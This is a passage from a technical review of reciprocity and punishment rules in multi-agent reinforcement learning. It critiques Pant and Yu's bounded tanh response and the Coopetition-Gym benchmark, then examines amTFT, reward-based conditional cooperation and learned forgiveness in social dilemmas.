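Pant and Yu write that the core developer's response stays negative at first and only slowly returns to neutral, but by their formula it is strongly positive in quarter 6. Even the averages they print would make it positive, because 17 is more than 16.25. In their account, the core developer's quality recovers only to 10 by quarter 8. Something other than the reciprocity signal would have to explain this, and lost trust is the obvious candidate. But the example doesn't include a calculation of trust or a formula that converts a response into a change in quality.

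The appendix contains the same reversal. In the proof that recovery takes between k and 2k rounds, a partner defects by δ for one round and then returns to its usual level. Pant and Yu correctly derive a signal of +δ/k for the following rounds. They then state that the signal may be zero or negative until the defection leaves the window, and use −δ/k to calculate the agent's withdrawal. The proof therefore doesn't establish the limits on recovery time. Under the signal's definition, the agent punishes the partner for one round and then rewards it.

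Their descriptions would fit a different rule, in which the agent compares the partner's recent average with a fixed standard. Under that rule, a single defection would lower the average for k rounds, and the punishment would last for the time stated in the report.

### Trust as a brake on punishment

In the full model, trust reduces the reward for a temporary defection. Trust rises slowly when signals are positive and falls about three times as fast when they are negative, and it falls further if the agent depends heavily on the partner. The model also tracks damage to the partner's reputation. This damage limits how high trust can rise, and it fades by about 3% a round.

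This example uses the settings from the App Store simulation, where contributions run from 0 to 1. Trust starts at 0.7, dependence is 0.88, and the partner's contribution drops from 1 to 0 for one round. The agent's trust falls to 0.40 and hardly recovers over the next five rounds. With k = 5 and κ = 1, the punishment multiplied by trust is 0.53, and the five later rewards add up to 0.40. A defection that would have earned a small net reward now brings a net loss of 0.13.

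But the same factor also weakens the next punishment as trust falls. At a trust of 0.40, a second full defection draws 57% of the first punishment, and at zero trust the agent doesn't punish at all. A new partner that starts with a trust of 0.3 faces a third of the punishment that a partner with a trust of 0.9 would face for the same offence. This makes it harder for the agent to deter the partners it has most reason to worry about.

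*Coopetition-Gym v1* acknowledges that an agent with little trust will largely ignore both cooperation and defection by its partner, on the grounds that reciprocity needs some trust to work. It presents this as a strength because the simulated relationships become harder to exploit by defecting late. The formula responds most strongly when a trusted partner defects, but after that response, once trust has collapsed, the partner has little left to lose by continuing to defect.

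Pant and Yu's reason for the trust factor applies only to rewards. An agent that fears exploitation should hesitate to return a favour from a partner it distrusts, but that fear is no reason to be lenient when the partner defects. The agent could multiply only its positive responses by trust and punish at full strength regardless of trust.

Lost trust also partly makes up for the weaker punishment. Pant and Yu include the partner's payoff in the agent's utility, with a weight that rises with trust. Unlike the reciprocity term, this term depends on the agent's own contribution, which increases the partner's payoff. With a dependence of 0.88 and a trust weight of 1, the agent counts each point its partner receives as 1.50 points of its own when trust is 0.7, 1.23 when trust is 0.40, and 0.88 when trust is gone. The agent therefore has less reason to contribute for as long as trust stays low.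 In the model as written, this lasting change may punish a defector more than the hyperbolic tangent does, although the agent never stops valuing a partner it depends on.

### The App Store simulation

Pant and Yu applied the model to Apple's App Store from 2008 to 2024, with Apple, large developers and small developers as the three actors. They divided the period into five phases, from early growth through disputes over Apple's 30% commission to the lawsuit that Epic Games brought in 2020 and a partial recovery. They scored each phase on up to 12 criteria, such as the direction of change and the response to violations, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the simulation matched events. The model scored 43 out of 51 on the criteria that applied, or 84.3%. Their threshold for success was 83%, so a score of 42 would have fallen short. *Coopetition-Gym v1* gives the result as 87.3%.

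The researchers wrote the rubric and did the scoring, and they gave some of the points for results they had built into the simulation. They lowered developers' cooperation by 0.15 when the commission disputes began, lowered large developers' cooperation by 0.40 and Apple's by 0.25 at the time of the lawsuit, and raised Apple's by 0.20 when it cut commissions for small developers. They then gave the model 5 out of 5 for the timing of the phases. They also gave it 5 out of 5 for developers responding more strongly than Apple, which follows from the higher dependence values they had given developers.

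The score for the size of the responses was much lower, at 2.5 out of 5, with zeros for the years of tension and crisis, when the simulated decline in cooperation was too small. Pant and Yu suggest that the hyperbolic tangent may level off too early for a crisis, but their settings make this unlikely to be the main cause. With κ = 1.2, a signal of −0.40 gives a response of −0.45, compared with −0.48 without levelling off. Even at a signal of −0.60, levelling off reduces the response by only 14%. The appendix, however, gives the model full marks for the size of the response during the crisis.

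The simulation doesn't test the moving average over k rounds either. The researchers chose a window of four quarters, but the simulation's equation uses a baseline that moves 8% of the way towards recent behaviour each quarter. After a permanent drop, half of the original signal remains after about eight quarters, whereas under a four-quarter average none would remain after four. The total signal over time is five times as large as under that average. The slower baseline deters a lasting decline better, but it has the same weakness against temporary ones, because the later positive signals again add up to the size of the original defection.

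In a further simulation, Apple halved its commission in 2019, two years before it actually cut the rate for small developers. Cooperation was 12% to 18% higher than in the main simulation. But the researchers represented the earlier cut partly by making the later conflicts milder, reducing the shock of the lawsuit from −0.40 to −0.10, so much of the improvement was assumed. The case shows that the model can produce a plausible history of a relationship when given its main conflicts. It provides little evidence that the response rule caused that history, or that another rule would have fitted less well.

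### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline removes the exploit. As the comparison above shows, a partner that stops contributing is punished in every round, and one that defects briefly gets no reward for returning. Pant and Yu give the example of a service guarantee, such as keeping a system available more than 95% of the time. They note that a fixed baseline has a clear meaning, but someone has to know the right level, and it can become outdated. A moving average adapts, but if everyone's contributions decline, the baseline declines too and hides the decline. They recommend moving averages for changing environments and fixed baselines for regulated ones with explicit standards.

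This advice treats drift as something that happens to a whole group. A single partner can also cause it on purpose, which is a reason to prefer a fixed baseline whenever the partner might be strategic, even if conditions change. But if a partner permanently loses half its income and can contribute only 5 instead of 10, an agent with a fixed baseline of 10 will punish it forever for something it can't help. An agent with a five-round average will accept the new level after five rounds, but it can't distinguish this partner from one that has chosen to contribute less.

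The choice of baseline also affects recovery from a feud, which depends on the agents' slopes when the baseline is fixed. If the agents use moving averages instead, two that have both cut their contributions stop punishing each other once their averages have fallen to the lower level. But if the response only adjusts their contributions up or down, nothing then raises them again.

The agent could use the higher of an agreed minimum and the partner's recent average as its baseline. With a minimum of 8, a partner could slip from 10 to 8 without lasting punishment, but the agent would keep responding to anything below 8. The agent would still reward a partner for returning to cooperation after a brief defection, unless it ignored positive signals or counted them only when the partner exceeded its earlier best.

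Punishment would be gradual if the rule compared the partner's recent average with a fixed standard, as the report's own descriptions seem to imply. Suppose the standard is 10, the average covers the current round and the four before it, and κ is 0.1 to suit the scale. If the partner drops to 0 and stays there, the response grows from −0.20 to −0.38, −0.54, −0.66 and −0.76, and remains at that level. A single defection draws only a mild response of −0.20, but it lasts five rounds. The agent therefore keeps punishing for four rounds after its partner has returned to full cooperation, which gives the partner several occasions to retaliate.

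To deter a partner willing to defect for a long time, the agent needs both a baseline the partner can't lower and punishments that don't shrink as trust declines. With the App Store settings, if the agent fixes the baseline but still multiplies its punishments by trust, a partner that defects fully in every round loses 43% of the agent's remaining trust each time. After five rounds, the punishment has fallen to 6% of its original size, and all the punishments the partner will ever receive add up to only 2.3 times the first one.

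## Reinforcement learners trained with the bounded rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. It also counts later rewards, so it can learn that taking advantage of a partner now reduces what the partner contributes in future rounds.

Pant and Yu's reciprocity term can't influence an agent that maximises only its current reward, but it might influence a learner that looks further ahead. In May 2026, Pant and Yu released Coopetition-Gym, a platform for training such learners. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, they ran 16 training algorithms in 20 simulated games, or environments, under three reward settings. They used seven random seeds, which determine an agent's starting point and its random choices, and later added more for some combinations.

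In seven of the algorithms, each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards. The other nine use centralised training, in which agents also learn from what the others observe, although each acts on its own observations after training.

### Where the hyperbolic tangent enters the reward

In every round, the environment gives each agent a payoff that depends on all the agents' contributions. The reward setting then determines what the agent learns from.

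| Setting | Reward | Includes the hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The agent's own payoff | No |
| Integrated | Its own payoff, its partners' payoffs weighted by how much it depends on them, and the reciprocity term | Yes |
| Cooperative | The average payoff of all agents | No |

According to these equations, only agents in the integrated setting encounter the hyperbolic tangent. Other descriptions of the platform differ. In a figure caption in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, the payoff itself depends on the state of reciprocity, which would bring the hyperbolic tangent term into all three settings. The paper adds this term to the payoff, but *ReciprocalDilemma-v0*, Coopetition-Gym's documentation page for a two-agent game, multiplies the payoff by a factor derived from the term.

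The choice between adding and multiplying could determine whether the term affects learning at all. In the two-agent game, the term's largest value is 0.65 points a round, at full trust. With the platform's standard payoff function, an agent that contributes 50 out of 100 receives about 79 points a round for its own contribution alone. If the platform adds the term, the strongest response changes the agent's reward by less than 1%. If it multiplies the payoff by one plus the term, the strongest negative response reduces the payoff by 65%.

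Either way, the term reduces the victim's reward, although the documentation page says it reduces the defector's. The defector loses reward only if the victim learns to contribute less in response.

### Five games of reciprocity

Five of the 20 environments use the reciprocity term. In ReciprocalDilemma, two identical agents play a continuous prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, each contributing between 0 and 100. The sensitivity κ is 1. The memory window is five rounds according to the documentation and ten according to the paper's appendix.

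In Coopetition-Gym's *gift exchange*, an employer sets a wage and a worker then chooses how much effort to make. The worker depends more on the employer than the employer does on the worker, so the worker's response is 2.3 times as strong as the employer's. In Coopetition-Gym's *IndirectReciprocity-v0*, four agents see how each has treated the others, so an agent can gain from cooperating with one partner when the rest respond to its reputation. The fifth game is the App Store model from the previous section.

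In GraduatedSanction, six agents share a common resource for 200 rounds. The setup is meant to reproduce a principle that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that manage shared resources well: sanctions start mild and increase with repeated violations. According to Coopetition-Gym's *GraduatedSanction-v0*, a lower κ of 0.8 keeps the response proportional, and a ten-round memory makes the response escalate when an agent keeps defecting.

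The formula produces neither effect. Suppose an agent that has always contributed 50 stops contributing. Its partners compare its contribution with its own average over a ten-round window, so they stop responding once the window contains only zeros. The signal is weakest in the tenth round, at −5, but even that triggers 99.9% of the maximum response. A persistent defector therefore faces nearly the maximum response for ten rounds and none after that.

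By the formula, an agent loses 1.50 points when all five of its partners defect. If only one agent defects, each of the others loses 0.30 points and the defector loses nothing through the term itself. But the documentation adds up five partners' responses to a maximum of 1.50 points, as if a defector could lose that much when everyone sanctions it.

### What the learners earned

Pant and Yu report the return (the total reward over a complete game), averaged over the five reciprocity environments in the integrated setting. The table shows eight of the 16 algorithms, plus two fixed policies for reference.

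| Policy | Training | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| COMA | Centralised | 126,000 |
| ISAC | Independent | 122,000 |
| QMIX | Centralised | 118,000 |
| Tit for tat | None | 110,000 |
| VDN | Centralised | 107,000 |
| MADDPG | Centralised | 94,000 |
| LOLA | Independent | 78,000 |
| MAPPO | Centralised | 62,000 |
| Random contributions | None | 43,000 |
| IPPO | Independent | 31,000 |

Tit for tat, which here copies the partner's last contribution, earned more than 12 of the 16 trained algorithms did, including LOLA, which anticipates how its partner will learn. IPPO and a related algorithm that trains by playing against itself did worse than contributing at random. COMA's lead over ISAC is too small to be statistically reliable.

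The result for tit for tat is weak evidence about punishment. If every agent uses tit for tat, starts at the same contribution level and makes no mistakes, they all repeat their first contribution and never have to respond to a defection. A high return for a trained algorithm isn't proof of reciprocity either, since the integrated setting already rewards agents for raising their partners' payoffs.

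Contribution levels would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report them for the reciprocity environments. It also doesn't report separate returns for ReciprocalDilemma and GraduatedSanction. In another group of environments, on collective action, ISAC agents typically settled at 35% to 45% of the maximum contribution.

The paper compares returns across all three reward settings for only one reciprocity environment, the App Store model. The best independent algorithm's return was 8.1% higher than the best centralised one's in the private setting, but 1.7% lower in the integrated setting and 3.5% lower in the cooperative one. These figures compare training methods and do not measure how much the agents cooperated.

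Pant and Yu also calculate the percentage by which the return drops from the integrated setting to the private one. The median drop for the reciprocity environments is 29%, and they interpret drops of this size as a sign that what agents learn depends on whether their partners' payoffs count. But much of the drop may come from how the return is calculated. In ReciprocalDilemma, an agent in the integrated setting adds half of its partner's payoff to its own. The return of two agents with equal payoffs would therefore be a third lower in the private setting even if their behavior didn't change.

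M3DDPG, which prepares each agent for the worst its partners could do, also failed in four of the five reciprocity environments, where 15 runs ended with undefined values instead of returns. Seven of these runs were in ReciprocalDilemma and three in GraduatedSanction. All 15 used seeds that Pant and Yu added after the original seven. They do not identify a cause. They exclude the failed runs from the averages, so M3DDPG's average return of 88,000 covers only the other runs.

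### An audit without the trained agents

Pant and Yu present a behavioural audit that tests how a trained agent responds when its partners change their behaviour. In the first part, all agents contribute the same fixed share of the maximum, and the researchers vary this share from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. At four of these levels, they also test what happens when one agent halves its contribution. In the second part, all agents start from a contribution of 50% and one of them follows a scripted pattern of defection. This agent defects throughout, only at the beginning, from some later point onwards, or only in the last round, or it gradually reduces its contribution over the last fifth of the game.

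A pattern counts as exploitative here if the defector gains and its partners lose. A sudden switch to defection was not exploitative in any of 504 tests. A gradual reduction was exploitative in 6 of the 20 environments, but the gains were only 0.004% to 0.41% of the usual return.

These numbers describe the environments, because the trained agents' decisions play no part in the tests. Pant and Yu acknowledge this for the first part, where every algorithm gave identical results because the contributions were fixed in advance. The second part has 60 experiments, one for each environment and each of three seeds, with no variation by algorithm. The partners apparently kept contributing 50% whatever the defector did. The audit therefore can't show whether trained agents react gradually, abruptly or not at all. Pant and Yu still conclude from it that trained agents do not exploit opportunities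 to defect late in the game.

If the partners never withdrew cooperation, something in the reward formulas, such as the loss of trust, must have made sudden defection unprofitable. Pant and Yu attribute the small gains from gradual reduction to a threshold below which the sanctions don't detect a deviation. The hyperbolic tangent in ReciprocalDilemma is unlikely to be that threshold, because a reduction from 50 to 0 over the last 20 rounds lowers the contribution by 2.5 points a round, and even the first step draws 98.7% of the maximum response.

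A test of the agents themselves would pair each trained agent with a scripted partner. The partner would contribute 50 points for some time and then drop by 1, 3, 10 or 50, and the researchers would record the agent's contributions in the following rounds. If the agent cut its contribution more after larger drops, its response would be graded. If it made the same cut after a drop of 3 as after a drop of 50, it would have learned something close to a threshold.

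### Matching the sensitivity to the range of contributions

There is reason to expect a threshold, because when contributions run from 0 to 100 and κ is 1, a deviation of 3 points already draws 99.5% of the maximum response. The agent therefore responds almost identically to a partner that withholds 3 points and one that withholds all 100.

Nothing in the documentation suggests that the platform divides contributions by 100 before applying the formula, which would avoid this problem. Coopetition-Gym's *Theoretical Foundations* allows the signal to be any real number. In the response table on the GraduatedSanction page, a deviation of 2 points draws 92% of the maximum response and one of 5 points draws nearly all of it, so the table must use the original scale. Lowering κ from 1 to 0.8 makes little difference on that scale, because it noticeably changes the response only for deviations of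 less than about 3 points.

Pant and Yu note that the response levels off at a deviation of about 1.5, which they consider a typical change from one round to the next. If partners varied that little, the response to their ordinary fluctuations would be graded, but learning agents vary their contributions on purpose to discover what works. If a partner's contributions vary independently around a steady level with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the memory window is five rounds, the signal exceeds 3 points in either direction in about 78% of rounds. The agent would then effectively receive a full reward or a full punishment at random for most of its training.

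The signal that updates trust has the same form and the same problem. Coopetition-Gym's *Parameter Reference* recommends κ = 1 for this signal. At that setting, an agent loses about 30% of its trust in a partner that falls 3 points short of its baseline, practically as much as it loses after a complete defection.

To choose κ, a designer can decide what share q of the maximum response a deviation of size d should draw, and then set

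κ = artanh(q)/d,

where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. If a full defection of 100 points should draw 76% of the maximum, κ is 0.01. If it should draw 96%, κ is about 0.02. More generally, a value of κ chosen for contributions between 0 and 1 has to be divided by 100 when contributions run from 0 to 100. The table shows the response as a percentage of the maximum.

| Deviation in points | κ = 1 | κ = 0.8 | κ = 0.02 | κ = 0.01 |
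|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 66% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 98% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 76% |

If the response directly determines how much cooperation an agent withdraws, κ also affects whether feuds die out. The slope g equals κM, so a ceiling M of 100 points and κ = 1 give g = 100. If two such agents measure deviations from full cooperation and one falls short by 0.01 points, the other withdraws 1 point, the first then withdraws 76, and the next reply is full defection. At κ = 0.01 the slope is 1, which is at the top of the narrow range that both deterred defection and let feuds die out in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

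Rescaling κ does not make GraduatedSanction escalate. At κ = 0.008, the response to an agent that drops from 50 to 0 starts at 38% of the maximum and fades to 4% by the tenth round. The response would grow only if partners used a fixed standard like the one in the previous section.

Pant and Yu's training runs do not isolate the effect of saturation. Every run that includes the reciprocity term uses the hyperbolic tangent, and changing from the integrated to the private setting removes both the term and the weight on partners' payoffs. GraduatedSanction and ReciprocalDilemma differ in κ, but also in the number of agents and the game. A direct test would train the same algorithms in one game under three response functions: a hyperbolic tangent, a straight line with the same initial slope, and a threshold. It would need a κ of about 0.01 or 0.02, because at κ = 1 the hyperbolic tangent would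 be nearly impossible to tell apart from a threshold set at a point or two.

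## Punishment sized to the partner's gain: approximate Markov tit for tat

The sensitivity κ of a hyperbolic tangent response has to suit the units in which partners contribute. An agent avoids this problem if it measures each deviation by the points the partner gained from it. Nine years before Pant and Yu published their rule, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) designed such an agent in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their method, approximate Markov tit for tat (amTFT), limits punishment by calculating how long the agent should defect.

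The method is for games where cooperation takes more than one move. In Coins, two players move around a 5 × 5 board and pick up coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Most moves are only steps towards a coin, so copying the partner's last move would achieve nothing. The agent also meets its partner only once, so it has to respond within that one long game.

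### How the agent keeps its account

Before it meets a partner, the agent learns two policies by training against a copy of itself. It learns a defecting policy when each copy maximises its own points, and a cooperative one when each maximises the sum of both players' points.

In the actual game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's moves with the one that policy recommends. If they differ, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times. The partner makes its actual move in half of the simulations and the recommended move in the other half, and both players cooperate from then on. The partner's estimated gain is its average score with the actual move minus its average score with the recommended one.

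The agent adds up these gains. Once the total exceeds a threshold T, it calculates how many rounds of mutual defection would reduce the partner's payoff by more than α times the total, where α is a constant greater than 1. It then defects for that many rounds, resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation.

The table applies this to the prisoner's dilemma with partial contributions, using T = 1, α = 1.5 and δ = 0.9. The partner loses 2 points over one round of mutual defection, 3.8 over two and 5.4 over three, discounted to the start of the punishment.

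| Partner's behaviour | Total gain | Loss required | Rounds of defection | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back 0.2 in three rounds | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Defects fully once | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Holds back 0.4, then defects fully | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3 | 5.4 |

The agent withdraws all of its cooperation in each round of punishment. The punishment lasts longer when the partner gains more, so the partner's total loss is roughly proportional to its total gain. Apart from rounding up to whole rounds, the partner can't reduce its punishment by combining two deviations into one, as it could under a saturating response.

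The published pseudocode is inconsistent, first computing the punishment length from the partner's total gain but then setting it from the threshold T. In the example, using T would result in one round of defection for every offence. A partner that defected fully would then profit, because it would gain 2 points and lose 1.8 after discounting.

### When the punishment deters

Let d* be the most that a partner can gain from any single move, and L its loss if permanent mutual defection replaced cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the partner does best to cooperate whenever the agent does, provided that

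L > d*/δ

at every point in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, L is 2/(1 − δ) and d* is 2, so δ has to be above 0.5. This is the same limit as for the grim trigger, because the agent can make a punishment as long as necessary, and it is below the 2/3 that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives for tit for tat.

The proof assumes that the agent estimates gains exactly, punishes any gain above zero, and has a partner that knows when it is being punished. It also assumes that defecting is a best response for the partner during a punishment. The partner therefore doesn't have to cooperate while the agent punishes it, whereas under tit for tat it would. Cooperation resumes when the punishment period ends.

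Because the punishment starts one round after the offence, α should be at least 1/δ, or 1.11 at δ = 0.9. A higher α leaves room for underestimating the partner's gain and reduces what the agent loses to a partner that always defects. With α at 1.5, such a partner exploits the agent in one round out of three and averages 2.33 points, while the agent averages 0.67. With α at 6, each punishment lasts nine rounds, and the partner averages 1.4 points and the agent 0.9. But a mistaken punishment does more harm when α is high.

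A higher threshold T prevents mistaken punishments but lets the partner keep a gain of up to T. This concedes much less than tolerating small deviations in every round. Under amTFT with T = 1, a partner that held back 0.29 every round would exceed the threshold in the second round. It can keep at most 1 point in total without being punished, because its accumulated gain doesn't decay over time.

The agent adds up past gains without interest, which slightly favours slow cheating. A partner that holds back 0.05 gains 0.1 points a round and exceeds the threshold in round 11. Discounted to the first round at δ = 0.9, its gains total 0.69 points and the punishment loses it 0.63.

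### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents for Coins and 18 for a version of the video game Pong. In their Pong, a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so their combined score is highest if nobody scores. They matched the strategies against each other in games of fixed length and averaged the results over 1,000 games per pairing. For comparison, they included a grim agent, which defects permanently once its partner makes a move that departs from the cooperative policy.

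The table shows the results for Coins, with the agent's points first and its partner's second.

| Agent | Cooperating partner | Defecting partner | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68, 68 | −56, 109 | 68, 68 |
| Always defects | 109, −56 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Grim | 109, −56 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| amTFT | 69, 65 | −14, 32 | 63, 63 |

A partner facing amTFT earned about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting, and two amTFT agents kept most of the value of full cooperation. The grim agent did no better than one that always defects, even when its partner was fully cooperative. Several routes to a coin are often equally good, but the grim agent treats an unexpected one as a defection. An amTFT agent calculates that the unexpected route gained its partner nothing and keeps cooperating. This comparison supports measuring deviations by their value, but it doesn't test calculated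 punishments against fixed ones, because the grim agent differs from amTFT in both how it measures deviations and how it punishes them.

The defecting partner still earned 32 points, compared with 2 against another defector, because the agent gave it another chance after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α each time, which would reduce repeated exploitation but make punishments grow without limit. An agent that made occasional mistakes would then end up close to the grim trigger.

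The evidence from Pong is weaker. The summary of results lists a 2.5-point advantage for a partner that cooperates with an amTFT agent, but in the full table of scores the partner gets −4 whether it cooperates or defects. In a later comparison using the same trained pairs, the same researchers found an advantage of 2.6 points. amTFT probably does deter defection in Pong, but only slightly.

In another Coins test, a new agent learned from scratch to maximise its own points against a fixed opponent. It learned to exploit an opponent that always cooperated but to cooperate with amTFT, and both players earned more as a result. This tests exploitability better than a match against a fixed defector, because the learner can search for other ways to cheat. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) extends the idea by using a search algorithm to approximate the best response to an agent.

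### Errors in the account

Small errors add up in amTFT. If an agent overestimates its partner's gain by 0.01 points per move, the total reaches a threshold of 1 after about 100 moves, and the training games in Coins last 500 moves on average. Even errors that average zero eventually push the total over the threshold. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the agent has about a 64% chance of punishing a fully cooperative partner within 500 moves. Simulation avoids part of this problem because the agent records a gain of exactly zero when its partner makes the recommended move.

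Simulating every unexpected move is slow, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried training a network to predict the gains instead. Cooperative players never take each other's coins, so a network trained only on their games is unreliable at judging those moves. The researchers had to add games with selfish and random moves to the training, and the agent still did somewhat worse than one that used simulations.

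One mistaken defection can also start a feud between two amTFT agents. Suppose A and B both use the settings from the example and B defects once by mistake. A then defects for two rounds. B is still cooperating in the first of these, so it records a gain of 2 points for A and then defects for two rounds. B's punishment ends one round after A's, so A punishes B for that last round. Under the published algorithm, the pattern repeats every three rounds and each agent averages 2 points, less than the 2.5 in a tit-for-tat feud.

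B could end the feud by recognising A's defection as a punishment, as a contrite player would, but the algorithm has no step for this. The feud is the result of a calculation for the simple game. In Coins, two amTFT agents earned 63 points each instead of 68, so any feuds there must have been rare or short.

The account also measures what the partner gained, which may differ from the harm it did. A partner that hurts the agent without benefiting adds nothing to the total. If the partner gives up some of its own points to hurt the agent, the total falls, and the partner can use that credit to cheat later.

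### Judging by results

An amTFT agent has to see its partner's moves, know the partner's rewards and be able to simulate the game. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed an alternative that needs much less information. Their agent looks only at its own average reward so far. It cooperates while this average is above a threshold and defects while it is below, using policies trained in the same way as for amTFT. The threshold is

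(1 − a) × average reward under mutual cooperation + a × average reward when exploited,

where a, the slack, is between 0 and 1. In the prisoner's dilemma the two averages are 3 and 0, so a slack of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards settle regardless of how play began. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour leaves the agent's reward below the threshold in the long run, the partner gets no more than it would under mutual defection. A partner can also speed up the return to cooperation by giving the agent extra reward.

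Neither guarantee covers a partner that keeps the agent just above the threshold. With a threshold of 2.7, a partner that holds back 0.09 in every round leaves the agent with 2.73 points a round and gains 0.18 a round indefinitely. Under amTFT, the same partner's total gain would exceed a threshold of 1 in the sixth round. A long history of cooperation also delays the response. After 900 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner can defect fully for 100 rounds before the agent's average falls to 2.7.

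The researchers tested the rule in Fishery, a game in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point. They swim across the lake as they mature and are then worth 3. A cooperative agent leaves the young fish for its partner. The reward-based agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. An amTFT agent couldn't have played this game without a way to infer its partner's moves.

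The researchers also compared both methods in Pong and in a riskier version. In risky Pong, a player who concedes a point has a 10% chance of losing 20 points, instead of always losing 2, so the average loss is the same. The table gives the loss to a defector relative to what two defectors would get.

| Game | Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Loss to a defector | Partner's advantage from cooperating |
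|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Reward-based | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Reward-based | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler agent did at least as well as amTFT. In risky Pong, it often noticed a defector too late, because the heavy losses were rare and the games lasted only 1,000 steps, so a partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting. The amTFT agent still deterred defection because it judged each move by its expected consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good agent needs information about both actual and expected consequences.

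### What later work changed

Both methods assume that the players agree on what cooperation is. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines games in which they may not. In one, the players can coordinate on payoffs of 4 and 1, which have the higher total, or 2 and 2, which are equal. In a version of Coins with a similar conflict, amTFT agents that aimed for the highest total treated some moves by partners that aimed for a fairer division as defections, and punished them.

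Stastny and colleagues gave the agent a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing, the agent checks whether its partner is following another standard on the list, and if so, it picks a standard again at random. Cooperation improved considerably and failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. But a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility, since an agent that accepts either division will end up with the one the partner prefers.

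The original method is also limited to two players and two fixed policies. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) trained a network to estimate a partner's degree of cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) considered groups in which A can help B, B can help C and C can help A, but nobody can directly repay the player who helped them, so ordinary tit for tat fails. Its agents tracked who was helping whom around the whole circle and did better than selfish agents, although they had difficulty working out who could help whom.

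Other researchers have tried to do without the pre-trained policies. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents that learn their own response, but these agents did not match amTFT's near-perfect cooperation in Coins. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, kept the running total but based it on how the partner's actions affect the agent's own expected reward, so it also counts harm that brought the partner no gain. The agent also subtracts its own effect on the partner, so that retaliation offsets the harm.

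*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) keeps the threshold on accumulated gains but replaces the calculated punishment with one that lasts a fixed number of rounds. This is simpler, and the agent no longer has to estimate how much its partner loses from a punishment. But a partner about to exceed the threshold has an incentive to take as much as it can in that round, because the punishment will be the same however much it takes.

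## Agents that learn to reciprocate or punish

Most of the response rules discussed so far were fixed before play began. An agent that learns its response instead may punish too leniently, too harshly, or not at all. A partner that also learns can find weaknesses in a rule without understanding it, by trying different actions and repeating those that bring higher rewards.

### Learning how much to forgive

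In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, 2,500 simulated agents learned while playing the donation game with one another. An agent that cooperated lost 0.5 points, and its partner gained 1. Each agent started with a random probability p of cooperating after its partner cooperated and a random probability q of cooperating after its partner defected. After each set of games, every agent adjusted p and q in the direction that would most increase its own average payoff. Its learning rate determined the size of the adjustment.

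When all agents had the same learning rate, they ended up defecting almost all the time. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached a generous tit for tat that forgives half of all defections. Its members earned almost as much as if they had always cooperated.

The difference p − q is the slope of an agent's response. If a partner cooperates 10 percentage points less often, an agent with a slope of 0.5 cooperates 5 points less often. An agent therefore gains by cooperating more only if its partner's slope is above c/b, the ratio of the cost to the benefit, which is 0.5 here. The random starting strategies have an average slope of zero, so at first every agent gains by cooperating less. Forgiveness soon falls to almost zero in both types of population.

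The next stage depends on the slow learners. By the time they have changed much, the fast learners are already defecting in nearly every round. An agent loses points by forgiving such partners, but its response to cooperation hardly matters because they rarely cooperate. The slow learners therefore stop forgiving defections but still return cooperation, much like tit-for-tat players. If there are enough of them, other agents gain by cooperating with them. Forgiveness then rises again until the slope has fallen to about 0.5.

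Differences in learning rate matter only early on. A population that started with varied rates still reached generous tit for tat when the researchers gave all agents the same low rate after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that started with equal rates still ended in defection when the researchers introduced varied rates at that point.

Selfish learners can thus reach the weakest response that still deters defection, but this outcome is fragile. At a slope of exactly c/b, a partner earns the same whatever it does. If the agents become slightly more forgiving, their partners gain by cooperating less, and the researchers proved that a population with equal learning rates then never returns to generous tit for tat. They also disturbed the strategies of randomly chosen agents in 500 simulations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates. All agents went back to reliably returning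 cooperation in every simulation with varied rates, but no agent did so in any simulation with equal rates.

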